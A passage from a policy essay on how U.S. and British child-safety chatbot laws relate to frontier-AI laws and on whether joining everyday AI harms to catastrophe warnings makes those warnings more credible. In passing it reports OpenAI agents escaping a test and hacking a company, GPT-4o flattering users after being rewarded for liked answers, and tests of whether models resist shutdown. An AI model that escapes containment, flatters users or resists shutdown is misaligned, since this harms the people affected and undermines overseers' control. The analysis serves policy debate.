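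New incidents explain the chatbot laws better than they explain the frontier laws. Garcia's lawsuit in October 2024 and the Raines' in August 2025 put chatbots and suicide in the news while SB 243 was taking shape. But Newsom vetoed AB 1064 after the same deaths, so the incidents may have ensured that some chatbot law would pass but not determined how strong it would be. No comparable AI disaster occurred between the veto of SB 1047 and the signing of SB 53. OpenAI's agents did not escape until the summer of 2026, after New York had also settled the final text of its law.

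Separating the bills may still have affected which parts survived. Newsom could sign SB 243, with its suicide protocols, and on the same day veto AB 1064, which contained a ban he disliked. A single bill would have forced him to accept or reject both. Separation also ruled out a bargain that a combined bill would have allowed, in which supporters of SB 7 backed a frontier law in return for votes.

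Separate laws also give companies a definition to fight over in each bill. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) describes technology companies trying to word state chatbot rules so that some of their main products are exempt. An exemption for general assistants, for example, could leave a chatbot law with little effect on the products teenagers use most. Companies can try this with a broad law too, but they are more likely to face opponents who care about its other parts.

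### Could child-safety law lead to frontier rules?

Some campaigners see laws on children and chatbots as a first step towards rules on catastrophic risks. Transformer sets out this argument and cites polls in which 90% of Americans wanted Congress to put protecting children from AI ahead of the industry's growth, and 78% of Britons wanted safety checks on AI products before children could use them. Legislators would build something popular for children and later use it for other purposes. This could work in at least three ways.

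A duty to test is the most direct way for a law about one worry to help address others. Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media compares chatbots to car seats, which manufacturers have to test before selling them. Once a company must show test results before release, legislators can add another test by amending a list, without having to argue again over whether the state may demand tests at all. The company would already have staff who deal with the regulator, and independent testers would already have customers, though a test for weapons knowledge would need different experts.

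If judges in the chatbot cases rule that an AI system is a product whose maker is liable for its design, later plaintiffs can use that reasoning in suits over other harms. Lawsuits also force companies to hand over internal documents, which might show how they weigh safety against speed. But liability would be a weak protection against a disaster too large for any company to pay for.

A regulator's powers can also spread from one harm to another, but how realistic this is depends largely on which agency legislators choose. Reports under SB 243 go to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which is unlikely to be suited to assessing whether a model can escape control. Reports under SB 53 go to the Office of Emergency Services. New York's financial regulator, which oversees the RAISE Act, has wide rulemaking powers, but they come from a law on catastrophe rather than one on children.

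California's chatbot law therefore provides little of what the argument requires. It creates liability but doesn't require testing before release, and its regulator is a poor fit. The original version of AB 1064 would have required developers to have their products audited for safety. That requirement was the part of child-safety law that would be most useful against catastrophe, but it was also the hardest to pass. Legislators weakened the bill before passing it, and Newsom vetoed what was left.

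The order of events doesn't support the argument much either. California's frontier law came two weeks before its chatbot law. New York passed its companion law about a month before the RAISE Act, but legislators had already introduced the RAISE Act by then, so the companion law can hardly have led to it. A state can evidently pass both kinds of law, but these two states developed them at the same time.

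### Britain's Online Safety Act

Britain has a longer record of what happens after a campaign about children. Molly Russell, a fourteen-year-old from London, died in 2017 after seeing a lot of material about self-harm and suicide on social media. Her father became one of the best-known campaigners for regulation, and Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in 2023. The Act also covers terrorism, fraud and other illegal material that affects adults. The communications regulator, Ofcom, can demand information from companies, order reports by outside experts, and impose fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

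Legislators wrote the Act mainly for social media and search engines, but it also covers some chatbots, so powers made for one technology now apply to another without a new regulator. In November 2024 Ofcom told companies that the rules applied where users could share chatbots or their output with each other, or where a chatbot searched the web. A chatbot that only talked privately with one person could still fall outside the Act. In February 2026 the government said it would close this gap by applying the duties on illegal content to all chatbots.

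But the powers still mostly cover the harms they were written for. Ofcom can act when a chatbot encourages suicide or produces images of child abuse. Britain gave a separate body, the AI Safety Institute, the job of running tests such as whether a frontier model would resist being switched off. It set up the institute in 2023, around the time of the summit on catastrophic risks. The institute has tested models mostly by voluntary agreement with developers, not under the Online Safety Act.

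The Act's history also shows how a protection can be narrowed to children. An earlier draft required large platforms to state how they dealt with material that was legal but harmful to adults. After complaints about free speech, the government removed those duties in November 2022 and kept the ones for children, leaving adults with tools to filter what they saw. A campaign that relies on the public's sympathy for children may get rules that cover only users under 18, though a model that helps build a weapon is just as dangerous when an adult uses it.

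### When legislators think they have dealt with AI

Legislators might also pass a chatbot law and then move on to other issues. Politicians who have voted to protect children can say they have acted on AI, and few voters will ask whether the law covers frontier models. Weiss, however, argues that concern for children has brought safety into a debate that had been about beating China. Both effects could occur, since AI safety can get more attention while most of the resulting laws deal with one part of it.

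The number of bills somewhat supports the more pessimistic view. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists three states with frontier laws as of October 2026. These figures aren't directly comparable, because most bills never become law and one state's rules can reach the few companies that develop frontier models. It is also too early to know what the states that have just passed chatbot laws will do next.

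California's follow-up bills to SB 243, SB 300 and SB 1119, were also about companion chatbots. Passing a law about one worry may lead people to focus on improving that law, including the officials who run it, the campaigners who thought it too weak and the companies that want it changed. They then have less reason to work on a different worry. Ambrose, who works for a technology think tank, thinks many of the chatbot bills already go too far and would prefer parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. A committee can spend years debating how far chatbot laws should go without discussing frontier models.

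Child safety and the regulation of frontier models could even compete. Several proposals to override state AI laws have made an exception for child safety. SB 53 states that it won't apply where federal law preempts it. If Congress passed a law with that exception and didn't replace the state rules on frontier models, SB 243 could survive while SB 53 lost its force. Members who voted for the federal law could still say they had protected children from AI.

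## Do warnings of catastrophe gain or lose credibility when joined to other worries?

Campaigners who hope that laws on chatbots will lead to rules on frontier models are counting on worries about chatbots to make warnings of catastrophe more credible. Someone who has seen a chatbot feed a friend's delusions may indeed find it easier to believe that developers could lose control of a stronger system. But worries about chatbots could also make the warnings less credible, because people who have seen a chatbot invent a refund policy may decide that such an error-prone machine could never threaten anybody.

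Credibility can mean that people believe a warning, that they trust the people who give it, or that legislators act on it. Researchers can measure all three, but none of them shows whether the warning is true.

In September 2026 the three measures gave different results. The Quinnipiac University Poll that found 73% of Americans concerned about human survival also found that only 24% had a lot of or some trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 74% had little or none. So at least 47% of Americans (73% plus 74%, minus 100%) were concerned about human survival but distrusted the executives whose warnings had been in the news. Although 86% wanted companies to be required to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, Congress passed no such law that autumn.

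Low trust may help explain the high concern. A person who thinks a car maker is careless will readily believe that its cars' brakes might fail, but won't want the company to write the rules on brakes. Distrust of AI companies could likewise make people more willing to believe that AI is dangerous and less willing to accept the companies' proposals for dealing with it.

### How joining the worries could help

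Warnings of catastrophe have come mostly from researchers and AI companies. If unions, teachers and parents' groups repeat them, the warnings reach people who would ignore an AI executive. But these groups may add political support without believing the warnings. A union could back tests of frontier models in return for help with a labour law, even if most of its members thought extinction far-fetched. The warning would then gain credibility with legislators but not with the union's members.

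Concrete cases can also make an abstract danger easier to grasp. In one experiment, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a short story about an AI risk, such as biased facial recognition, a harmful chatbot or the design of a chemical weapon. One version of each story followed a single victim, and the other gave statistics on the scale of the problem. Every story raised concern, but those about a victim raised it more, apparently because readers found them more vivid.

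The most compelling story was about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. It was the only one set in an imagined future; the others came from news reports. Campaigners may therefore be able to make a catastrophe vivid without using a case about chatbots or bias.

A vivid case can also distract people from the wider issue. *The As-If Machine* (2026) tested a program that helps people imagine how distant policy decisions could affect their own lives. In the first study, on science funding, 13% of the responses describing the program's failings mentioned focusing on a personal predicament instead of the policy. A reader of Sewell Setzer's story may likewise think about one boy and one company, and see no connection to frontier models.

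### When odd behaviour is evidence of a larger danger

Some people treat the faults of current chatbots as evidence about future systems. They argue that developers who can't stop a chatbot from flattering its users won't be able to control a system that plans better than they do. The argument works only if the cause of the fault would persist in a more capable system.

Air Canada's chatbot misstated a refund rule. False answers have become rarer as models have improved, so this error is weak evidence about systems far more capable than today's. Sydney's declaration of love was more alarming, but the model was continuing a dark conversation, and a program can write "I love you" without pursuing any goal.

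GPT-4o's flattery is better evidence, although it frightened fewer people. OpenAI caused it partly by rewarding answers that people liked, and something similar could happen whenever developers reward what they can measure instead of what they want. A more capable system might be better at earning the reward without doing what its developers intended. But flattery is still far from catastrophe, because OpenAI could withdraw the update. To be dangerous, a system would have to hide its faults or resist correction.

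The OpenAI agents that hacked another company come closest to what the warnings describe. How much the incident shows depends on whether the test rewarded breaking into computers. If so, the agents did what their training encouraged, and only the barriers around them failed. If not, the training failed too, which is more worrying.

A calculation can show why some early failures should change people's minds more than others. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that developers will lose control of much more capable systems. On that estimate, developers lose control in 100 of 1,000 possible futures and keep it in 900. The table uses invented figures for how many of these futures would include each early failure.

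| Early failure | Futures where developers lose control (out of 100) | Futures where they keep it (out of 900) | New estimate of losing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot writes something bizarre | 95 | 810 | 10.5% |
| Flattery returns after developers try to remove it | 60 | 270 | 18% |
| Agents escape a test and hack a company | 50 | 90 | 36% |

The bizarre message hardly changes the estimate, because chatbots would write such things in nearly every future, safe or not. The hack changes it a lot, because 50 of the 140 futures with a hack end badly.

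A sceptic can accept that the hack happened and still reject the 36% estimate. If agents would also escape from tests in 450 of the 900 safe futures, the estimate stays at 10%. People who disagree about the incident may therefore differ on how many accidents to expect from a technology that eventually turns out safe. Early aircraft, for example, crashed often, and flying became safer partly because engineers studied the crashes.

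*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet. It rejects visions of the future that treat AI as "akin to a separate species". Readers who accept that AI is like these earlier technologies will expect many early accidents even if AI turns out well, so they have less reason to be alarmed by any one accident.

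### How joining the worries could hurt

People also commonly make the opposite inference, from errors to weakness, even though AI can be excellent at one task and poor at another. They may ask how a chatbot's successors could overpower anybody if the chatbot can't get a refund rule right. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between tasks where success is easy to check and long, open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had written. Yet *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that in the same month, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards. The attack would need an impractical amount of computing power, but it still alarmed cryptographers.

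A system also doesn't need to be reliable to do damage. A hospital can't use software that reads only one scan in 100 correctly, but a hacking program with a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 95% chance of getting in at least once in 300 attempts. Errors are therefore a poor reason to dismiss the risk of attacks that are easy to repeat. They are a better reason to doubt that AI will soon improve itself without human help, because that would require open-ended research, which Kapoor and colleagues found AI does poorly.

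A contested subject could also give the whole cause a partisan label. In 2024, during a dispute over the meaning of "AI safety", Mike Solana, an executive at a venture capital firm, complained to Albergotti that people were deliberately confusing the survival of civilisation with the diversity of AI-generated pictures. In *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a study of Americans and Germans, the researchers expected Republicans to resist controls on AI meant to reduce bias, but to be more open to controls in the name of safety, which fits conservative ideas about security.

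In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which draws on surveys from 2022 and 2023, Republican officials were less likely than Democratic ones to support bias audits of hiring software. But the party gap was almost as large for government regulation of AI in general (a coefficient of −0.363, compared with −0.386 for the audits). This suggests that many Republicans would have objected to regulation whether or not anyone mentioned bias. Another question asked about rules to make AI "safe, robust, and fair", but because it combined three aims, the answers can't show whether "fair" reduced Republican support.

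AI had not become a partisan issue among the public by early 2026. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and found that opinion on AI was not polarised, although trust in scientists to keep the public's interests in mind differed by party. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents.

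The gap between liberals and conservatives over extinction itself is a stronger warning sign. YouGov found that it grew between 2023 and 2026, but didn't establish whether arguments about bias or jobs contributed to it. Even without those arguments, warnings of catastrophe could come to seem partisan, for instance because a Republican president's advisers dismiss them.

Joining the worries also gives listeners more claims to check, and one bad claim can make them distrust the speaker. In the first round of its focus groups, Engagious found that people weren't persuaded that AI makes its users dumber, because those who used it didn't think it had done so to them. Most people can't check a claim about rogue AI against their own experience, so they may doubt it if the same speaker was wrong about AI making people dumber.

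Despite the weak claim, those participants supported all the policies on offer. Campaigners can limit the danger by saying how certain each claim is and dropping those that people know to be false. Optimists have the same problem. When Engagious tested a speech in favour of rapid AI development, participants didn't believe many of its promises about health, food and the economy.

### Whom people trust

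The most common objection to the companies' warnings is that they are self-serving, and people with very different politics make it. On the left, Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation but opposes leaving its design to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was leading the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead has the most to gain if everyone has to slow down. A warning that a product is dangerously powerful can also attract investors.

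A company's financial interest in a warning is a reason to look for evidence that doesn't depend on the company, though it doesn't make the warning false. Such evidence includes outside tests, incidents that other people can investigate, and the views of researchers who gain nothing from the warning. Actions that cost a company money are also better evidence of sincerity than essays. VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic pushed back its release schedule and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. That probably cost it money, though six weeks is a modest sacrifice for a company that warns of losing control.

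Some critics argue that talk of extinction lets executives dominate the policy debate and push for self-regulation. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) accepts that executives are prominent, but notes that other people also take part in the debate, and questions whether talk of extinction made the executives prominent. They run some of the world's best-known companies, so journalists and politicians would probably listen to them anyway.

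Americans trust independent scientists more than Congress to make decisions about AI. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports that 54% had at least some trust in independent scientists, compared with 36% for Congress. Only 13% trusted the chief executives of AI companies a lot, and 34% didn't trust them at all. But when asked whose judgement on regulation they would trust more, 34% chose their member of Congress, 26% an AI chief executive, and 40% weren't sure. AI companies, including Anthropic and Microsoft, sponsor the organisation's annual gala, which makes the unflattering results for executives more convincing.

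The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that university researchers were among the most trusted sources of guidance on AI safety, but one in five adults trusted nobody. The institute campaigns for strict regulation, so it has an interest in showing that people would rather listen to outsiders than the industry.

These surveys ask whom people trust in general. A person may distrust executives but still take notice when one of them warns against their own product. To measure the effect of the speaker, researchers would have to give two groups the same warning, attributing it to an executive for one group and to a scientist for the other.

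### The slowdown debate of autumn 2026

The companies' warnings that autumn tested all three kinds of credibility. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, argued that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on reducing risk could keep up. He listed losing control of AI together with its use in cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. He acknowledged that such warnings had brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture, which is when companies shape rules to suit themselves.

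The federal government didn't hurry to respond. President Trump's adviser David Sacks told CBS News that the concern was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Sacks wanted product liability, rather than a system of official approvals, to keep AI companies in check, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), though liability offers little protection against a catastrophe. At the end of September, the leading companies signed a voluntary agreement at the White House to police themselves.

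On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five elements:

1. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models.
2. Outsiders would test and audit them.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies.
4. A speed limit would stop AI from building its own successors without enough human control. VandeHei and Allen describe a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one.
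5. The law would control the overall pace of frontier development, and the government could block training or releases.

Amodei still opposed a complete pause, which he called infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

None of the five elements deals directly with jobs, although the September essay gave economic disruption as one reason to slow down. Slower progress would give workers more time to adapt. But a translator who has already lost most of her work might conclude that Amodei mentioned jobs only to win support for something else.

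Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture" because big companies can absorb fixed costs that small ones can't. If compliance cost $10 million a year, it would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earned $10 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that earned $20 million. If the law applied only to companies with revenue above $500 million, as most of the duties in California's SB 53 do, the start-up would pay nothing. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and modify, and exempting small companies could leave those models unregulated. Even if Sacks is right about who would profit, the danger could still be real.

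*Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that lawmakers in both parties were tired of executives who promised prosperity and warned of doom, sometimes in the same appearance. Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, wrote to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary". Mowshowitz (2026), who takes extinction seriously, made a related complaint from the opposite side of the debate in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He was frustrated that Amodei began with AI's great potential and asserted without argument that all would turn out well if everyone did their jobs.

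Anthropic also lost trust for reasons unrelated to its predictions. Curi reports that Amodei met with Trump in late September without disclosing safety incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites. One official said the company was "hiding the ball". Anthropic replied that it had briefed the government after completing its reviews.

Anthropic proposed a safety bill that would have overridden state AI laws and defined a catastrophic incident as one causing at least 50 deaths. California's law has a similar threshold, but Anthropic's drew a backlash, and a senior member of its policy staff withdrew parts of the bill. The threshold shows how one worry can get in the way of another. Fifty deaths is a fairly low number for a law on catastrophe, but to a parent whose child died after talking to a chatbot, it may seem to mean that one death doesn't count. The clause overriding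 state laws could also have lost the company allies.

Democrats were meanwhile combining the worries for their own purposes. Chris Murphy, a senator from Connecticut, told Curi that his party should campaign on the AI industry's political money and on data centres, and "go on offense to protect workers and kids". That might win the cause more voters, but Republicans who fear a catastrophe would find it harder to join a campaign aimed at their own president.

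Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how fast that transformation happens. They acknowledge that slowing AI down can provide valuable time. But they criticise people on both sides who treat AI's capabilities as all that matters, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence. A hospital that can keep working after a cyberattack is safer whether the attacker is a criminal using AI or an AI agent acting on its own. A legislator could support such resilience without trusting Amodei's forecasts. Resilience helps less against a system that can get around every defence, which is what people with the most extreme worries expect.

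VandeHei and Allen report that Congress had passed no new law 11 weeks after the first essay. This doesn't show that joining the worries made the warnings less credible. Only two days after the essay appeared, Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, called agreement on federal regulation that year almost unimaginable. An election was due in November, the parties already disagreed about state laws, and the president favoured rapid development. A warning about catastrophe alone would have met the same obstacles.

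### What experiments have tested

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* measured belief in a warning about extinction alone, before and after an event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, spoke for about 13 minutes and then discussed the subject with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who also raised counterarguments. Soares and Kestin also wrote the study.

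The rise in the median estimate from 50% to 70% overstates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by only one. The average rose by only about six percentage points, and 61% of people chose the same range both times. Estimates rose most among those who knew little about the subject. None of the ten people who called themselves experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

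The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers with nearly the same question, the median answer was 5%, a tenth of this audience's initial estimate. Only 89 of about 180 people answered both times, and there was no control group. Some may have raised their estimates because they had just heard what the speaker thought. The study suggests that a warning about extinction alone can persuade interested newcomers, but it didn't test whether adding other worries would have made the talk more or less persuasive.

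Engagious came closer to testing that. Its researchers expected that a speech would gain credibility by starting with jobs, data centres and harm to children, and could then draw on that credibility when it introduced catastrophe. Conservatives found catastrophe plausible only once the speech described the hack, so agreeing about everyday harms evidently wasn't enough. But every group that heard about catastrophe also heard about the everyday worries, so these may still have helped.

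Hou and colleagues also used a mixed message, though they weren't studying the effect of mixing. Their text about danger came from three articles that covered major harms to society as well as catastrophic risks. The result on loss of control was inconclusive, but readers lost confidence in safety testing. This could be a problem for campaigners, because a warning that convinces people AI is dangerous may also convince them that the tests in a proposed law won't work.

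No published experiment seems to compare a warning about catastrophe alone with the same warning joined to other worries. Hoes and Gilardi had separate groups read about extinction and about immediate harms, but no group read about both. The message tests in America and Britain compared themes with each other but did not combine them.

A direct test would need at least four groups of readers. One would read about catastrophe, one about everyday harms, one about both, and one about something unrelated, in texts of equal length. Researchers would ask whether readers believed AI could escape control and whether they trusted the writer, and would offer them a real petition to sign. They could repeat the test with different writers and different everyday worries, since mentioning unemployment might make the warning more credible while mentioning bias might make it less so.

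To have a good chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points between two groups, researchers would need about 1,600 people in each, or roughly 6,300 across four groups. Also comparing warnings from an executive with warnings from a scientist would double that total. An effect on legislators would be harder to measure. Even if all 535 members of Congress took part and were split between only two versions of the warning, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about 12 points or more. The roughly 7,400 state legislators would make a better sample, and they are also the ones passing laws on AI.
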